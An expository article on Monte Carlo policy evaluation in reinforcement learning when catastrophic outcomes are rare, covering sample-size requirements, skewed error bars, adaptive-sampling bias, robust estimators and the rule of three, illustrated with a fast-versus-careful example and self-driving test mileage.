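# Monte Carlo estimation of policy value when catastrophic outcomes are rare

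## Policy value and the averaging of returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act step by step and receive a numerical reward as feedback. One of its basic tasks is policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward an agent will collect on average if it follows a fixed way of behaving, called a policy. The simplest method is to run the agent many times and average the total reward from each run. This is a Monte Carlo method, a term that more broadly covers any estimate based on random sampling. The average works well for card games and most routine tasks. It is harder to trust when one run in many thousands ends in a disaster that outweighs everything else, because most samples of a practical size contain no disaster. The average also means something different when the recorded runs come from testers who were trying to cause the disaster.

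### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the usual vocabulary. At each time step, the agent is in a state, chooses an action, and then receives a reward and enters a new state. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Anything the agent cannot change at will is part of its environment, including the rule that produces the rewards.

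One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. When the charge is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. Each can earns +1. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but a search on a low battery may drain it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot, for a reward of −3. If the battery survives the search with probability β and a search brings in r cans on average, the expected reward for that step is βr − 3(1 − β). This weights the ordinary good result and the unlikely bad one by their probabilities. The same calculation applies to rare catastrophes, with a much larger number in place of the 3.

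A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. "Always recharge when the battery is low" is a policy, and so is "search nine times in ten, otherwise wait".

An episode is one complete run of the agent from a starting state to a terminal state, after which the next run begins afresh. A play of a game or a trip through a maze is an episode. Episodes can end in different ways, such as in a win or a defeat, and the ending can carry its own reward. Here, a catastrophe is a terminal outcome whose loss is far larger than the return of an ordinary episode.

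The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Many problems discount it: they multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every further step of delay. If G is the return from step t and R the reward that follows a step, then

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ · G(t+1),

and the return after the last step is zero. This makes returns easy to compute backwards. In an exercise from the chapter, γ is 0.5 and the five rewards of an episode are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The return from the last action is 2, from the one before it 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and then 8, 6 and finally 2 for the whole episode.

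The choice of discount factor γ matters more than usual when catastrophes are possible. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 100,000 that occurs 500 steps from now lowers the present return by about 660. The numerical example below uses no discounting (γ = 1), so a catastrophe counts in full whenever it happens.

The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

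Q(s,a) = E[ G(t) | state s and action a at step t ].

The expected return is the average return over all the ways the episode could continue, each weighted by its probability. It need not be close to any return that is likely to occur. Action values are useful for an agent without a model of its environment because the agent cannot predict which action leads to the better state, and so needs a value for each action.

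### The Monte Carlo average

The companion chapter, *Monte Carlo Methods*, contains the algorithm. For action values and a fixed policy it goes like this:

1. Start an empty list for every state-action pair.
2. Run one episode with the policy and record its states, actions and rewards.
3. Go through the episode backwards from its last step, and compute the return from each step with the formula above.
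4. At each step, check whether the same pair occurred earlier in the episode. If it did not, add the return to that pair's list.
5. Take the average of each list as the estimate of Q for its pair, and go back to step 2.

The procedure does not require knowledge of the environment's probabilities, but it does require complete episodes, because the return is unknown until the terminal state. Each pair has its own list of returns, so its estimate does not depend on the estimate for any other pair. Temporal-difference learning, by contrast, estimates a state's value from the next reward and the estimated value of the next state.

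The check in step 4 makes this the first-visit version. Without it, this would be the every-visit version, which uses the return after every occurrence of the pair. An exercise in the chapter illustrates the difference with an environment that has a single state before the end. Each step gives a reward of +1, after which the episode continues or ends at random. From one episode of ten steps, the first-visit estimate of the state's value is 10, while the every-visit estimate is 5.5, the average of the returns 10, 9, 8, ..., 1.

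The every-visit estimate is too low on average here. A single episode of N steps always gives (N + 1)/2, but the true value is the expected value of N. The error shrinks with more episodes because longer episodes also contribute more visits, and in the limit the every-visit and first-visit estimates agree. They agree for any number of episodes if an episode can reach a given pair only once, as in the numerical example below.

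Long lists are unnecessary in practice. A count and a running mean for each pair are enough. When the n-th return G arrives, the new mean is

new mean = old mean + (G − old mean)/n.

After two returns of 10, the mean is 10. A third return of 4 changes it to 10 + (4 − 10)/3 = 8. This is the ordinary average of the three returns, so each return has equal weight regardless of order.

In the first-visit version, each episode contributes at most one return for a given pair (s,a). The episodes are independent runs of the same policy, so the returns in the list are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is Q(s,a) by definition. The expected value of their average is therefore also Q(s,a), so the estimate is unbiased. By the law of large numbers, the average converges to Q(s,a) as the list grows. If the returns have finite variance, the standard deviation of the error falls as 1/√n,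 where n is the number of returns, so halving it takes four times as many returns.

Unbiasedness describes the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole experiment, and convergence describes the estimate as the list of returns grows without end. Neither guarantee determines how far off the estimate from a single list of realistic length may be, because that depends on the spread of the returns.

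In blackjack that spread of returns is small. In *Monte Carlo Methods*, Sutton and Barto evaluate a player who stops only at 20 or 21 and otherwise asks for another card. A game returns +1, 0 or −1, and there are 200 states. After 500,000 simulated games the estimates are very close to the true values. After 10,000 they are rougher, especially in states where the player holds an ace that can count as 11, because those hands are less common. Sutton and Barto simulated a hundred million games to get an accurate reference value of about −0.277 for one particular hand. No single game could shift any of these averages much, since none can return less than −1. A single episode can shift the average much more when one terminal outcome can bring a loss thousands of times larger than an ordinary episode's gain.

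Averaging returns also can't estimate the value of an action the agent never takes. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, the lists of returns for the other actions stay empty however many episodes the agent runs. Sutton and Barto mention two remedies: starting episodes from every state-action pair with some positive probability, or using only policies that occasionally try every action.

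### The ordinary part and the catastrophic part

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, study this kind of average for rare events. Their estimator for a starting state is the mean return of the episodes that began there, and it is undefined if none did. In one of their examples, which involves a self-driving car, the episode continues as long as the car has not crashed.

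Their set-up also covers cases in which the only reward comes from an improbable exit from the ordinary states. Suppose a trip can end in a safe arrival or a crash, with a reward of 1 for the crash and 0 for everything else. The expected return is then the probability of a crash. Monte Carlo methods can therefore estimate this probability as they would any other value, and whatever is true of the average in general applies here too.

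Call this probability p: the chance that an episode ends in a catastrophe, under a stated policy and a stated distribution of situations. When the question is about an action value, p refers to episodes that continue from that state and action. Let g be the average return of the episodes that end without a catastrophe, and let L be the catastrophic loss, so that an episode with a catastrophe returns −L. Every episode belongs to one group or the other, and therefore

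Q(s,a) = (1 − p) · g − p · L.

Estimating p is much harder than estimating g. Almost every episode provides information about g, so a few hundred may be enough to estimate it well. Only the rare episodes that end in catastrophe provide direct evidence about p, and p multiplies the largest number in the formula.

The formula also assumes that a catastrophe can be measured on the same scale as an ordinary reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls this assumption the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis is open to doubt for an outcome such as a death. Even if it holds, someone has to judge how large L should be, because no number of episodes can determine it. The statistical difficulties start only after that judgement has been made.

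### Deployment and red-team episodes

The policy and the environment together determine p. A car that brakes a little late will seldom crash on empty roads but will crash more often in a crowded city, even though its policy is the same.

The deployment distribution is the distribution of situations, users and events that the policy encounters in use. For the car, it consists mostly of uneventful trips, but it also includes the rare trips in which a child runs out from between two parked vans, at the frequency with which they really happen. When people ask how safe a deployed system is, they are normally asking about p under this distribution.

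Red-team testing is a deliberate search for failures. Testers, who may be people or programs, put a system into situations they expect it to handle badly and record what it does. A tester of the car may have a dummy child run out on every trip, at dusk and on a wet road. The red-team distribution is the distribution of episodes that such testers produce. The aim is to find failures quickly, so testers have no reason to keep the situations in their everyday proportions.

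The Monte Carlo average does not correct for this by itself, because it converges to the expected return under whatever process produced the episodes. Sutton and Barto discuss a similar problem in *Monte Carlo Methods*, where the episodes come from a different policy than the one under evaluation, and the plain average converges to the value of that other policy. In red-team testing, the policy may be the one under evaluation, but the situations it faces are different.

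### A choice between fast and careful

In a small example, an agent chooses between two actions, "fast" and "careful", in a state that each episode passes through once. Without a catastrophe, the return is +10 after fast and +8 after careful. A catastrophe makes the return −100,000 after either action. Under the deployment distribution, the probability of a catastrophe is 2×10⁻⁴ after fast (one in 5,000 episodes) and 10⁻⁵ after careful (one in 100,000).

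| Action | Ordinary return | p | Ordinary part, (1 − p) · g | Catastrophic part, −p · L | True value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | +10 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 9.998 | −20 | about −10.0 |
| careful | +8 | 10⁻⁵ | 7.99992 | −1 | about +7.0 |

Careful is the better action by about 17 points. Yet fast gives the higher return in every comparison between two episodes that end normally, and nearly all comparisons are of this kind. Its 2-point advantage is visible in these episodes, but its 19-point disadvantage comes entirely from outcomes that occur in one episode in 5,000.

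With the same probabilities, careful ranks above fast as long as the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 10,500, so the ranking does not depend on the exact size of the loss. But if the catastrophe probability of fast were below about 3×10⁻⁵, or one in 33,000, with everything else unchanged, fast would be the better choice. To rank the two actions, an evaluator therefore has to distinguish a catastrophe rate of one in 5,000 episodes from one in 33,000.

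Someone who has only the recorded returns does not know any of the probabilities in the table. Can the plain average of those returns reliably rank careful above fast, and after how many episodes? If the episodes come from a red team, catastrophes are no longer rare in the data. What does the average measure then, and can anyone still recover the deployment value from it?

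## How the average behaves when catastrophes are rare

After 1,000 visits to each action, the plain average ranks fast above careful about 82% of the time. This happens even though the estimate for each action is unbiased, because an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in almost every sample.

### A thousand visits to the fast action

One visit to fast ends without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. The visits are independent, so the probability that all n of them end without one is

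(1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

For fast, p is 2×10⁻⁴. After 1,000 visits np is 0.2, and the probability of a clean sample is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%.

Each catastrophe replaces a return of +10 with one of −100,000. If k of the n visits end in catastrophe, the average for fast is therefore 10 − 100,010 · k/n, which leaves only a few possible results:

| Catastrophes in 1,000 visits | Probability | Estimate of Q for fast |
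|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | +10 |
| 1 | 16.4% | −90 |
| 2 | 1.6% | −190 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | −290 or lower |

No estimate in the last column is close to the true value of −10. Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates still average −10, because the estimator is unbiased. Most samples give an estimate that is 20 points too high, and the remaining 18% offset this with estimates that are at least 80 points too low.

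The number n counts visits to the state-action pair, which may be far fewer than the episodes run. In the example, every episode passes through the state once, but only episodes in which the agent chooses fast count toward n. If its policy picks fast in one episode out of 100, then 1,000 visits take 100,000 episodes on average. Running 100,000 episodes without an accident can therefore provide very little evidence about the action that causes accidents.

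More visits help, though slowly at first. In the next table, both actions receive the same number of visits. The standard error in the last column is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated experiments.

| Visits to each action | No catastrophe after fast | No catastrophe after careful | Average ranks careful first | Standard error for fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 99% | 18% | 45 |
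| 5,000 | 37% | 95% | 61% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 13.5% | 90% | 84% | 14 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 82% | 97% | 10 |
| 100,000 | almost 0% | 37% | over 99.9% | 4.5 |

The ranking of the actions becomes reliable well before the value estimates do. After 20,000 visits, the standard error for *fast* is still 10 points, but choosing the action with the higher average is right 97% of the time. A single catastrophe lowers an average over 20,000 visits by 5 points, while the actions' ordinary returns differ by only 2, so the evaluator is in effect choosing the action that has had fewer catastrophes.

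This rule works well here partly because fast is the worse action. If its catastrophe probability were one in 50,000, its true value would be +8, a point better than careful, yet an evaluator using the average would still reject it about 28% of the time after 20,000 visits to each action. So 20,000 visits are enough in this example, but an evaluator who didn't know the example's numbers couldn't have known that beforehand.

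### The number of visits an accurate estimate needs

To see how accuracy depends on n, score each visit 1 if it ends in a catastrophe and 0 if it does not. The average of these scores is the sample proportion, the natural estimate of p. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the standard error as a share of the true quantity:

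relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive this formula for engineering problems such as the failure of a bridge in an earthquake, and solve it for the sample size. For small p, a relative error of δ requires about 1/(pδ²) samples. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p visits: 500,000 for fast and 10 million for careful. In both cases the expected number of catastrophes is 100, and this number determines the accuracy. The required number of samples grows quickly as p or δ shrinks. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives an example with p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 1%, which requires 10¹⁰ samples.

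Beck and Zuev also point out that the method's accuracy depends only on p and n, regardless of how many variables describe a situation or how irregular the set of dangerous situations is. Many more sophisticated methods lack this robustness.

Why measure the error relative to p at all? An estimate of zero for fast is off by only 0.0002, which sounds excellent, but it removes the whole 20-point loss from the action's value. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, make the same choice for rare catastrophes in general. They call an estimate good if it lies within a fraction ε of p, so an estimate of zero always fails. They then use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation for any distribution with a known variance. To keep the chance of failure below α, it is enough to have

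n = (1 − p)/(p ε² α).

For ε = 10% and α = 5%, that is about 2,000/p, or 10 million visits to fast. A normal approximation gives about 1.9 million. The inequality's figure is safe but often larger than necessary, though both figures grow in proportion to 1/p.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that a better analysis of the same average could not avoid this growth. The number of catastrophes in the sample is a whole number, so if np shrinks towards zero, that number is almost certainly zero, and the chance of missing p by more than any fixed fraction below 100% tends to 1. Cheng and Weare likewise find that when the value of a state is small because the event is improbable, the plain average often needs a number of episodes inversely proportional to that value.

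The rare event can also be a success. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) considers long tasks where an agent must choose correctly at a series of forks. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each fork, so it falls exponentially with the number of forks, and the number of complete runs needed to estimate it is about its reciprocal. Starting the runs at a later fork removes the forks already passed, but those still ahead increase the number of runs needed by the same factor as before. With fast, similarly, starting every episode at the decision avoids the wasted episodes, but the number needed is still proportional to 1/p.

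The same arithmetic applies to the action value. A return after the fast action takes one of two values 100,010 points apart, so its standard deviation is 100,010 × √(p(1 − p)), or about 1,414. A standard error of 1 point therefore requires 1,414² visits, about 2 million. This is equivalent to a relative error of 5% in p, since 5% of the 20-point loss is 1 point. For the careful action, the standard deviation is about 316, and the same accuracy requires about 100,000 visits. A blackjack-like game with returns between −1 and +1 would need at most 10,000 visits to reach a standard error of 0.01.

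### Skew and error bars that vanish

Uncertainty is usually reported as a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the spread of the sample. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws has an approximately normal distribution, symmetric and bell-shaped. After 1,000 visits to fast, however, the distribution of the average is strongly skewed. Its median and most common value are both +10, its mean is −10, and a long tail runs down through −90 and −190.

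The skewness, a standard measure of this asymmetry, is about −1/√(np) here. For 1,000 visits it is −2.2, compared with zero for a normal distribution. It depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of catastrophes. Reducing its magnitude to 0.1 requires 100 expected catastrophes, or half a million visits.

The error bar is least useful when the sample contains no catastrophes. All 1,000 returns are then +10, so the computed standard error is zero and the interval runs from +10 to +10. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe this problem in tests of language models, where a model can easily get every question in a small test right or every one wrong. When they simulated tests with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. But they drew the true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1, so very few of the simulated tests involved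 rare events.

The shortfall is far worse for fast. A clean sample, which has a probability of 82%, gives an interval that misses the true value. With one catastrophe, the estimate is −90 and the computed standard error is about 100, so the interval runs from −286 to +106 and contains the true value of −10, as do the intervals for two, three and four catastrophes. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true value about 18% of the time, and when it does, it is too wide to be of much use. A clean sample still puts an upper limit on p, but finding that limit takes a different calculation.

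How many catastrophes make a normal interval safe? Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, start from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal one. Even if the evaluator knows the true variance, the actual coverage of a one-sided interval may differ from its nominal coverage by up to

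0.4748/√(np(1 − p)).

At np = 0.2 the bound is more than 1, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 percentage points, np has to be about 90, which takes 450,000 visits to fast. The true difference may be smaller than the bound, but nobody can rely on that without knowing p.

Bai and Lam argue that it is circular to estimate np, the expected number of catastrophes, from the sample and then conclude that the interval is roughly right. Inferring from 30 observed catastrophes that np is about 30 relies on the same kind of approximation that is in doubt. They prefer the exact interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution of the count. It always reaches its nominal coverage but is somewhat wider.

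Bai and Lam's analysis implies that, once catastrophes have appeared, the interval's half-width as a share of the estimate is on the order of one over the square root of the number of catastrophes. The 95% interval for p extends about 20% to each side of the estimate with 100 catastrophes, and about 98% with four.

Based on the rule, an evaluator could also fix the number of catastrophes in advance and let the number of visits vary, a plan Bai and Lam analyse. Stopping at the thirtieth catastrophe would take an average of 150,000 visits to fast and 3 million to careful. The sample size is then larger when p is smaller, and the evaluator doesn't need to know p beforehand. This is practical in a simulator, where thirty crashes take only computing time.

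### What Hoeffding's inequality guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds at every sample size and needs no normal approximation. It requires only that all returns lie within a known range of width a. The probability that the average of n returns exceeds the true value by ε or more is then at most

exp(−2nε²/a²).

This probability stays below δ if n ≥ a² · ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). In the example, a is 100,010, so about 15 billion visits to fast are enough for an error of at most 1 point with 95% confidence.

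The normal approximation gives about 5.4 million visits for the same one-sided guarantee. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not use p. It has to hold even if half of all visits end in catastrophe, in which case the variance would be 1,250 times larger than it is for fast. An evaluator who already knew that catastrophes were this rare could use fewer visits, but the test is meant to find out whether they are. For the 1,000 visits above, the inequality allows a probability of up to 99.99% that the average is 20 points too high. The actual probability is 82%, so the bound is correct but has almost no practical use.

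In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) use the inequality to explain why random testing works poorly when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses make up much of the expected total. They imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the car makes one-mile trips, the possibility of a crash widens the range of returns by a factor of about 10⁸. Because the bound contains a², it then requires 10¹⁶ times as many trips.

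Uesato and colleagues' argument is sound in outline, but a figure in the same appendix is wrong. They write that even after 2/p episodes, the chance of having seen no failure is more than 50%. The limit they give in the previous sentence, (1 − p)^(c/p) → e^(−c), gives e⁻² for c = 2, or 13.5%. The chance is above 50% only for fewer than about 0.69/p episodes, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For fast, this is 3,466 visits, while 2/p is 10,000. The mistake makes random testing look worse than it is, though a chance of nearly one in seven of missing the failure entirely is still a serious defect.

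The appendix also contains a smaller mistake. It states that the required number of episodes still grows in proportion to the range, a, when the allowed error, ε, grows with the range. But if ε is a fixed fraction of a, the range cancels in the displayed inequality, so an error of 1% of the range takes about 15,000 episodes whatever the range is. This correction helps little here, because 1% of the range is 1,000 points and the two actions are 17 points apart.

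### When the averages guide the agent's choices

So far the number of visits has been fixed in advance. A learning agent instead uses the averages to decide which action to try next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the basic scheme, Monte Carlo control, which changes the policy to take the greedy action in each state, meaning the one with the highest average return.

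Suppose a greedy agent tries fast and careful once each. It almost certainly gets +10 from fast and +8 from careful, so it chooses fast and keeps choosing it as long as no catastrophe occurs. Until then, its estimate for fast is 20 points too high. The first catastrophe comes after 5,000 visits on average. If it comes before visit 50,005, as it nearly always does, the average for fast falls below +8 and the agent switches to careful.

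The estimate for fast now stops changing because the agent no longer collects returns for it. Its final value depends on when the catastrophe happened. A catastrophe on the tenth visit leaves it at −9,991, and one on visit 3,466, the median, leaves it at about −19. The average over many such agents is about −160. The agent's estimate is much too high before the catastrophe and usually too low afterwards. The estimate is unbiased for a fixed number of visits, but here it is biased because the number of visits depends on the returns.

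Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that each option's average is, in expectation, no higher than its true mean if data collection favours options with good averages and the values seen from an unchosen option do not affect the choice among the others. This happens because an option with a lucky start receives more trials, which pull its average back towards the true mean, while an option with an unlucky start receives few or none, so its average stays low.

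In a small example, an agent has two options that each pay 1 or 0. It draws once from each, then once more from the better one, with ties going to the first. If both options pay 1 half the time, the expected average for the first is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) confirms that the bias is negative when the number of rounds is fixed, both for greedy choice and for two methods that explore more deliberately, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling. In its simulations with three options, all three averages were too low.

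In the example, the greedy agent settles on the right action after one catastrophe, but it can also settle on the wrong one. Suppose it tries each action 1,000 times before becoming greedy. In about 1% of such runs, careful leads to a catastrophe during the trial period, and its average drops to −92. The agent then nearly always prefers fast. As visits accumulate, the average for fast settles near its true value of −10, which is far above −92, so the agent has no reason to return to careful, even though careful is the safer action.

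With many actions, the opposite error becomes common. If ten actions are as dangerous as *fast* and one is as safe as *careful*, then after 1,000 visits to each, about eight of the dangerous actions will have had no catastrophes and will average +10. A greedy agent chooses among these and learns that each one is dangerous only after that action causes a catastrophe.

Psychologists know the second half of this pattern as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold stoves too. Denrell and March (2001) proposed it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* as an alternative to explaining risk aversion by personality or culture. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who sample a disappointing option less often rather than avoid it entirely, and who correct their overestimates but tend to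 keep their underestimates.

The two errors can occur together in people. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, which was slightly better on average. A student who relied on a few recent trials would tend to overlook the zeros and favour the risky button, while the hot stove effect would drive students away from it. Overall, students chose the risky button 48% of the time, but individual results were much more extreme, with one student pressing it in all 400 rounds and three pressing it only once. A zero in one trial out of five is not a rare catastrophe, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but cannot measure its strength for events like those in the example.

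Rare catastrophes can also make it hard for agents to improve their policies gradually. Lam and Meesena use stochastic gradient descent to minimize an ordinary cost plus a heavily weighted risk of catastrophe. The method repeatedly adjusts a decision in the direction that seems to lower the total. Small changes to the decision can alter the catastrophe probability enormously, so the total changes far more steeply among risky decisions than among safe ones. In their test problem, runs that began with risky decisions failed to converge at nearly every step size. Small steps made too little progress, and large ones overshot so far that returning took too long.

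Runs that began on the safe side, which Lam and Meesena call a safe start, converged once the step size was well tuned. They needed a safe start even though they had replaced the plain average with a much more efficient estimator. Without that estimator, a run from a safe start needed 10,000 times as many samples at every step to be as stable.

### Medians and clipped rewards

An average that resists extreme values, such as the median of means, seems suited to an estimate that one episode can move by 100 points. With the 1,000 returns from fast split into 20 blocks of 50, the median of means is the median of the 20 block averages.

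A block without a catastrophe averages +10, and a block with one catastrophe averages about −1,990. The median of the 20 block averages stays at +10 even if nine blocks contain a catastrophe. The estimate is therefore very stable, but almost always 20 points too high. It wrongly ranks fast above careful in practically every sample, whereas the plain average ranked them correctly 18% of the time.

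An error of 20 is well within the method's guarantee, which limits the error only to a multiple of the standard deviation of a block average. For blocks of 50 returns, that standard deviation is about 200 points.

Mean squared error is a misleading way to compare the median of means with the plain average here. After 1,000 visits, it is about 400 for the median of means and about 2,000 for the plain average, but a constant guess of +10, made without running any episodes, would also score 400. The plain average has a higher error because of its rare estimates of −90 and −190, which are the only ones that indicate the danger.

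The median of means does improve with more visits. If the number of blocks stays at 20, about half of them contain a catastrophe once the total reaches about 69,000 visits. At 100,000 visits, each block has 5,000, and the median is usually the correct −10. But by then the plain average also ranks the two actions correctly almost every time, so the median of means does not reduce the number of visits needed.

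Clipping causes a more serious error because more data cannot correct it. It replaces every reward below some floor with the floor itself, which makes learning more stable. With a floor of −100, the true clipped value of fast is about +9.98 and that of careful is about +8.00. Both can be estimated very accurately from a few hundred visits, and fast ranks higher. But careful is the better action only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 10,500, and clipping limits that loss to 100. Any floor above about −10,500 therefore gives the wrong ranking in the limit.

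Robust averages are useful when extreme values are errors, such as occasional nonsense readings from a sensor. In the example, however, the extreme value is a correct record of the outcome that matters most. Uesato and colleagues note that the exact error bound depends on the estimator, but they expect any method that relies only on random samples to have similar trouble. Any such method must have trouble when the sample contains no catastrophes, because 1,000 returns of +10 are the same data whether the true p is 2×10⁻⁴ or zero.

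### When the size of the loss is uncertain

All these calculations assume that the loss from a catastrophe is fixed and known. Real crashes range from a dented bumper to several deaths. If L stands for the average loss in a catastrophe, the formula for the action value still holds, but we have to estimate both L and p from the sample.

Suppose that catastrophic losses have a minimum of about 33,300, and that the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−1.5) above that minimum. The average loss is still 100,000, and the true value of fast is still −10. But half of catastrophic losses are below about 53,000, and 81% are below the average. The worst 1% account for about 22% of the expected loss. After fast, a loss in that worst 1% occurs once in 500,000 visits, so a sample with several catastrophes can still miss an important part of the expected loss.

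The standard error formula also fails here because the loss distribution has infinite variance, and the error of the average shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because the losses have no upper limit. If the exponent were −1 or closer to zero, the expected loss would also be infinite and the average would not converge to a finite value.

Estimating frequency and severity separately works better in this situation. Each visit still scores 0 or 1 for frequency, so the relative error formula for p holds no matter how much the losses vary. Estimates of severity can use evidence from outside the agent's own episodes, such as accident records, insurance claims or engineering studies of what a crash at a given speed does. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from observed large values to larger ones, can help estimate the tail. Bai and Lam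 caution that its results can depend heavily on settings that are hard to choose.

Keeping p and L separate also shows where more effort would help most. If the two estimates are independent, the relative error of the product p · L is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors. With errors of 10% for p and 50% for L, the total is 51%. Reducing the error in p to 1% would take 100 times as many visits (50 million for fast) and lower the total only to 50%, so the effort would be better spent on studying severity.

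A rough estimate of severity is sometimes enough to rank the actions. The ranking changes at an average loss of 10,500, so an evaluator who knows only that the average loss is between 30,000 and 300,000 can still rank them.

This assumes that catastrophes are equally severe after both actions, which should be checked separately. A crash at high speed is usually worse than one at low speed, and in that case careful has an even larger advantage than the table of true values shows. For fast to have the higher value, the average catastrophe after careful would have to be about 18 times as severe as the average one after fast.

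## What a test without a catastrophe shows

Although 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe give an error bar of zero width, they are strong evidence against a high catastrophe probability. If one episode in ten ended in catastrophe, a run of 1,000 without one would be practically impossible. The same run is hardly any evidence against a low probability, because it would be almost certain even if one episode in a million ended in catastrophe.

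### The rule of three

To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which the chance of n clean episodes, (1 − p)ⁿ, has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in the test would have been less than 5%. For 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe, the bound is 0.3%, or one catastrophe in 333 episodes. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it for surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves, and recommended it for more than 30 patients.

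The rule of three, 3/n, approximates the exact Clopper-Pearson bound for a binomial count. After k catastrophes in n episodes, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the catastrophe probability p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer. For k = 0 this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 0.299% for 1,000 episodes. The approximation is poor only in tiny tests. For ten episodes without a catastrophe, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule gives 30%. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance at the upper end, so its upper limit is higher, about 3.7/n. The one-sided limit is about 4.7/n after one catastrophe and 6.3/n after two.

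The 95% means that, whatever the true p is, a bound calculated this way falls below p in at most 5% of repeated tests. The probability that p is below 0.3% is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a prior distribution for p.

### The value that a clean test leaves open

The value of fast is 10 − 100,010 · p, so a bound on p also bounds the value. At p = 0.3%, the value is about −290, so a thousand clean episodes are compatible with any value from about −290 to +10. The range for careful is about −292 to +8, so we cannot tell from two clean tests of this length which action has the higher value.

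Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that careful has a positive value. Its value is 8 − 100,008 · p, which is positive if p is below about 8×10⁻⁵. By the rule of three, certifying this takes about 37,500 episodes without a catastrophe. Careful's true p is one-eighth of the limit, but it would complete that many episodes without a catastrophe only 69% of the time.

| Clean episodes | Upper bound on p | Lowest value left for careful | Chance that careful stays clean |
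|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3×10⁻³ | −292 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3×10⁻⁴ | −22 | 90% |
| 37,500 | 8×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 3×10⁻⁵ | +5 | 37% |

A policy whose true p is a fraction f of the limit passes with probability 0.05^f. A policy exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, and one with half that p passes 22% of the time. Requiring zero catastrophes therefore usually rejects a policy that is twice as safe as it needs to be.

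An evaluator can reduce this waste by allowing one or two catastrophes. A test of 59,300 episodes with at most one catastrophe supports the same claim about careful, and careful passes it 88% of the time. If the test allows two catastrophes in 78,700 episodes, careful passes 95% of the time. But the evaluator has to choose the plan before the test. If the evaluator plans for 37,500 clean episodes, then extends the test to 59,300 after seeing one catastrophe, a policy exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Outside a simulator, a test that allows two catastrophes may also be unacceptable.

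### Road miles and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, and farther if one occurred. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

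At the time, Google's self-driving cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. A fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of the same record. Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does no worse.

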